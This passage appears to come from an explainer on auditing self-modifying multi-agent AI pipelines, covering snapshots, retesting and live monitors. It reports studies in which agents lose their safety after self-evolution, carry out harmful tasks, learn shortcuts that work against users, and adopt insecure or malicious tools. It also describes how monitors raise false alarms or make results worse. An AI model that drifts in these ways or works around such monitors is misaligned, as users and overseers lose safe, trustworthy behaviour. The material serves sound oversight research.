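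Some changes cannot be undone without a reset, although the standard theory assumes that a machine can get from any state to any other. After an agent retrains its model on a bad example, there may be no series of inputs that restores the old model, in which case the auditor gets only one chance to test it.

These results also require a limit on the number of states. If the real machine may have *k* more states than its specification, the test becomes longer by a factor of *d*^*k*, because the extra states can work like a combination lock that opens only after the right inputs in the right order and resets after any mistake. With 10 possible notes and six extra states, the factor is a million. A language-model agent's memory is free text, so no useful limit exists unless its designers impose one. This difficulty is in addition to the lower bounds on tests for systems that stay fixed.

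In theory, testing becomes much easier if the auditor can read the system's state. Lee and Yannakakis describe a "status message", an input that makes the machine report its current state without changing it. If the status message is reliable, the auditor only has to try each transition and read the resulting state. For a pipeline, the closest equivalent is a copy of the memory that the harness takes directly. Asking the agent what it remembers is a poor substitute, because the agent may leave something out and may store the question, which would change its state.

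### How self-modifying agents drift

Most measurements of drift look at whether an agent refuses harmful requests, because that is easier to score than whether it starts a cascade. They still show that an agent can pass a test and later fail the same test.

Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through a set of software problems three times and write down strategies that had helped. Before this, the agent refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code. With those strategies in its context and the underlying model unchanged, it refused 54.4 percent, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

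That experiment does not show why the agent refused less often, since any long text added to the context might have distracted the model. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They let agents built on seven models collect experience only from harmless tasks, such as using websites or putting away household objects, and then gave them harmful tasks. The share of harmful tasks the agents carried out rose by 1.8 to 14 percentage points across all 21 combinations of model and benchmark.

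The researchers then replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 37 percent of a set of harmful browser tasks before it collected any experience, 51 percent with the experience, and 38 percent with the extra instructions. Other models showed the same pattern, so the content of the memories mattered more than their length. Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to memories that describe how to finish tasks but never when to refuse them. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then also refused harmless requests.

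When agents collected experience continuously, most of the rise came early, and no model returned to its starting level. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline. A retest soon after an agent starts learning would therefore catch much of the change, but not all of it.

Retraining can cause a more gradual decline. Shao and colleagues measured the safety of models that wrote their own training tasks, testing them every 10 steps during a 200-step training run. Safety fell gradually throughout, and no single update accounted for the decline.

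Agents can also learn shortcuts. In another experiment, the researchers wrote 40 histories in which an action, such as a customer-service agent giving refunds, had usually earned good feedback. They then presented a new case where that action was against the interests of the user or the company. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action in more than 60 percent of cases. The researchers designed the histories to tempt the models, so this result does not measure how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. But the manufacturer's checking agent could similarly learn that people prefer approvals to questions.

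Tools are a further problem because agents tend to accumulate them. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, agents created and reused tools with possible security weaknesses in over 76 percent of cases, and they failed to reject malicious external tools nearly 93 percent of the time. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes tool libraries as a ratchet, since a dangerous tool that proves useful stays in the library, and safe tools can become dangerous in combination. An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs, and adding another tool creates 20 more. Companies can counter this accumulation by deleting tools.

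The leading models of late 2026 are newer than those in these experiments and may drift at different rates.

### Snapshots, retests and limits on change

#### Saving and restoring the pipeline

A snapshot is a saved copy of everything in the pipeline that can change: memory, prompts, tools, model version and the connections between agents. An auditor can start every test from the same snapshot and discard the changed copy afterwards, so the pipeline doesn't learn from the audit. Snapshots work only if every part can be saved, and a company that rents its model from a provider may not be able to keep an old version.

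Hierons notes in *Using a Minimal Number of Resets when Testing* that resets can make testing more expensive and less effective. In the manufacturer's case, resetting to a clean snapshot before every test would hide the Monday trigger. The auditor should also start tests from snapshots of the pipeline in real use, with months of accumulated memory, and run some tests for a whole week without a reset.

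Regular snapshots also help to date a change. If an old test passes on the snapshot from 1 March and fails on the one from 31 March, a binary search through the daily snapshots in between can find when it began to fail by testing about five of them. This assumes that the test kept failing once it started, and a pipeline whose output varies randomly needs several runs per snapshot.

#### Retesting after each change

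The auditor can retest a changed pipeline using saved triggers and their replay records. Running 50 triggers 20 times each takes 1,000 runs, and a pipeline that stores something after every order changes too often to repeat them all each time. The auditor has to decide which changes call for a full retest. A new tool or model probably does, while ordinary memory entries could wait for a weekly test.

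There is no agreed standard for testing systems that change between tests. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop where 30 experts discussed open problems. The questions they left for research include when a system needs continuous checks instead of a single certificate, who should watch for drift after release, and what evidence should justify recertifying a changed agent.

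An auditor who compares each version only with last week's can miss a slow rise in failures. Suppose the failure rate starts at 2 percent and rises by one percentage point a week. By the usual formula for comparing two failure rates, detecting the rise from 2 to 3 percent takes about 3,000 runs of each version, so a weekly comparison with fewer runs will probably miss it. After 20 weeks the rate is 22 percent, and about 30 runs of each version are enough to distinguish that from the original 2 percent. An auditor should therefore keep the first approved version and compare later versions with it, as well as with last week's.

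An auditor also learns little about new triggers by rerunning old ones. If the auditor runs the old ones on the live pipeline instead of a copy, the agents may learn the right response to those particular notes, and the tests will keep passing while similar notes still cause failures.

#### Restricting what can change

The manufacturer could replace the agent's free-text memory with three fields, each with two possible values. The memory would then have eight states, and the auditor could test every note in all of them. The manufacturer could also delete memories after a month or require a person to approve new tools. It could also store the source of each rule, which would have prevented Thursday's failure by applying a supplier's number format only to that supplier.

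Each restriction gives up some of the benefit of learning, and Zhao and colleagues found with stored refusals that a safer memory can also make an agent less useful. Putting certain contracts outside the agents' control gives up less. If ordinary software blocks any order below a tenth of last year's sales, and no agent can edit that software, the check applies whatever the agents have learned, though it protects only against failures that somebody could write down as a rule.

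### Auditing while the pipeline runs

Tests before release cannot cover every state that an adaptive pipeline may reach, so an auditor may also want to monitor it while it runs. An auditor tracing a failed run has the whole record and knows that the run failed, while an auditor monitoring a live run has only the steps so far and must decide whether to allow the next one.

#### An alarm at each step

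Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a small language model with seven billion parameters to decide after each step whether to let the run continue or raise an alarm that names a step and an agent. They built a collection of about 2,300 runs on mathematics, programming and general tasks. Some runs succeeded, and the others contained either an inserted error or a natural one that several models had agreed on.

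Training had two stages. First, the model saw pairs of unfinished runs that were identical except for the decisive error at the end of one, and learned to continue in one case and raise an alarm in the other. Then it practised on further runs and earned rewards for valid answers that named the right agent and came close to the right step. On runs that the researchers had kept out of training, it compared with the best commercial model as follows:

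| | AgentForesight | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs with a false alarm | 2.4% | 43.2% |
| Failing runs with the exact step identified | 59.5% | 54.0% |
| Average distance from the right step | 0.59 | 1.77 |
| Combined score for exact steps (F1) | 66.4 | 46.6 |

AgentForesight and DeepSeek-V4-Pro differ mainly in how often they raise false alarms. If 50 of the manufacturer's next 1,000 runs fail, then at these rates AgentForesight would identify the error exactly in about 30 of them and interrupt 23 good runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would do so in about 27 and interrupt 410 good runs.

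The false-alarm rate could be higher in practice because Zhang and colleagues removed successful runs that contained invalid tool calls or steps that strayed from their goal. Real pipelines often make such mistakes and recover, and an auditor trained on cleaner runs may raise a false alarm when they do. The model was also weaker on general tasks, scoring 48.7, compared with 77 on mathematics and 79 on programming.

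On the Who&When benchmark, AgentForesight found the right step 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 38.1 percent for GPT-4.1. These percentages match 15 of 26 and 16 of 42, so they appear to come from different numbers of runs, and the comparison may favour a model that raised fewer alarms.

A different kind of monitor looks for unusual patterns between agents. In *Auditing Cascading Risks in Multi-Agent Systems via Semantic-Geometric Co-Evolution*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a program on normal runs to predict what the next round's messages will be about and how information will flow between the agents. The measure of flow distinguishes redundant connections from bottlenecks that many agents depend on. The program raises an alarm when the next round differs too much from the prediction.

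In tests on teams of 12 to 15 agents, the full monitor had an AUROC of 0.88 for runs with an attack, meaning that a randomly chosen risky run scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one 88 percent of the time. A monitor that used only message content reached 0.71. The full monitor gave its warning an average of 10.2 rounds before the first openly harmful message, compared with 5.8 for the content-only monitor.

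For failures without an attack, the AUROC was 0.83 and the reported warning time was 3.4 rounds. It is unclear what event the researchers counted back from, since those runs contained no openly harmful messages. This kind of monitor also depends on normal behavior staying stable. If the manufacturer's orchestrator legitimately rearranges the agents, the prediction will be wrong, and someone will have to retrain the monitor.

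#### Placing a limited number of checks

Checking every step with a language model can cost more than the task itself. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BRA-Audit*, describe a method for deciding which steps to check with a fixed budget. They give each step *u* a weight

*w*(*u*) = gap × reach

where the gap is the number of rounds since anyone last audited the agent responsible, and the reach is the number of steps that *u* can affect, counting itself. A step's weight counts at that step and again at each later step that depends on it, until a check intervenes. The method repeatedly adds the check that removes the most weight from the total.

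Suppose the manufacturer's pipeline is a chain of four steps: forecast, schedule, approval and order. If the auditor checked every agent in the previous round, all the gaps are 1 and the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1. A check at the forecast stops its weight of 4 from counting at the three later steps, a reduction of 12. A check at the schedule also covers the forecast, so it removes 4 + 3 = 7 from each of the two later steps, a reduction of 14. A check at the approval gives a reduction of 9, and one at the order gives none. If the auditor can make only one check, the method places it at the schedule, where the reduction is largest.

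If nobody has checked the forecasting agent for three rounds, its weight rises to 12. The reductions become 36, 30, 17 and 0, and the check moves to the forecast. The method redraws the connections after every round, so it can also track a pipeline that changes its own connections.

When a check finds a problem, the system blocks the affected messages, returns to an earlier point and repeats the work. Wang and colleagues tested this with a fifth of the agents producing false information. On a set of coordination problems, the average score was 0.816 without an attack, 0.441 with one, and 0.821 with the attack and the checks. Across three kinds of task, the method used 17.2 to 40.6 percent fewer tokens than two more thorough defences, which usually scored slightly higher. It still used about twice as many tokens as an ordinary run on the coordination problems.

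The researchers varied the budget on 150 reasoning questions. The system answered 92.0 percent correctly without an attack and 39.3 percent with one. With checks, the results were:

| Share of possible steps checked | Correct under attack | Tokens per question | False alarms without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76.0% | 6,900 | 0% |
| 40% | 86.0% | 8,200 | 4.7% |
| 100% | 89.3% | 11,300 | 12.0% |

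Most of the benefit came from having checks at all. With a random 40 percent of the steps checked, the system answered 82.0 percent of questions correctly, so careful placement added four points, or six more correct answers. Careful placement helped more on an open-ended research task, raising the score from 0.821 to 0.902.

#### When acting on a good prediction does harm

A monitor can predict failures well and still make the results worse, as Vasudev, Russak and colleagues reported in *The Intervention Paradox* (February 2026). They trained a small model, the critic, to predict during a run whether an agent would fail, and its AUROC on new tasks was 0.94. When the critic predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning to the agent's context.

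On questions that required combining several facts, an agent running on MiniMax-M2.1 completed 64.0 percent of tasks without the critic and at most 38.5 percent with it. On a harder set of general tasks, the agent's success rate fell from 46.7 percent to at most 16.7 percent when the critic was added. The success rates of two other models fell much less, and one of them did not drop at all on the first set with the best settings.

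The explanation is simple arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of runs that fail without intervention, *r* the share of those that intervention rescues, and *d* the share of good runs that it ruins. The success rate then changes by

*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

which is positive only if *p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*). When most runs succeed, there are few failures to rescue and many good runs to ruin.

Suppose 5 percent of the manufacturer's runs would fail without intervention, and intervention rescues 60 percent of them. If it also ruins 2 percent of the runs that would have succeeded, the success rate rises by 3.0 − 1.9 = 1.1 percentage points. If it ruins 4 percent, the success rate falls by 0.8 points.

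Nearly all the damage on the first set of tasks came from interventions in the first two steps, often when an agent abandoned a correct answer. For one model, Qwen-3-8B, the critic was barely better than chance at choosing when to act. The agent succeeded in 57 percent of tasks without intervention, 51 percent with the critic, and 49 percent when the same number of interventions came at random moments. A perfect critic, acting only on runs that would otherwise fail, would have raised success by only 4 to 8 percentage points across the three models. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would have raised it by 7 to 11 points. That also assumes a perfect judge, and it requires a sandbox if the agents can place real orders.

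Intervention did help on simulated household tasks. In a trial of 50 tasks, about 89 percent of runs failed. The trial gave *r* = 12 percent and *d* = 56 percent, so intervention should help if more than 82 percent of runs fail. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best statistically clear improvement was 2.8 points.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend such a trial before switching on a monitor that intervenes, but fifty tasks may be too few. In their own trial, only about five tasks succeeded in each repetition, so the estimate of *d* rests on very little data. For the manufacturer, 50 runs would contain two or three failures, too few to estimate *r*. Random variation also changes some runs' results without any intervention, which inflates both rates.

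The experiments used single agents and two simple interventions, so the percentages may not apply to pipelines. The arithmetic still applies, and it fits the results for BRA-Audit, whose gains came from runs in which a fifth of the agents were faulty and failure was common. Zhang and colleagues measured where in a run AgentForesight raised its alarms, which does not establish whether acting on them would prevent the run from failing.

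The least disruptive response to an alarm depends on the pipeline's next action. If that action is placing an order, the manufacturer could let the agents keep working and hold the order for a person to check. A false alarm would then delay the order but would not change what the agents do. The harness could also save a snapshot at each alarm, so the auditor could start a new test from a state the pipeline reached in real use. Because *p*, *r* and *d* can all change as the agents learn, the manufacturer would need to repeat the trial after major changes to check whether the monitor still helps.
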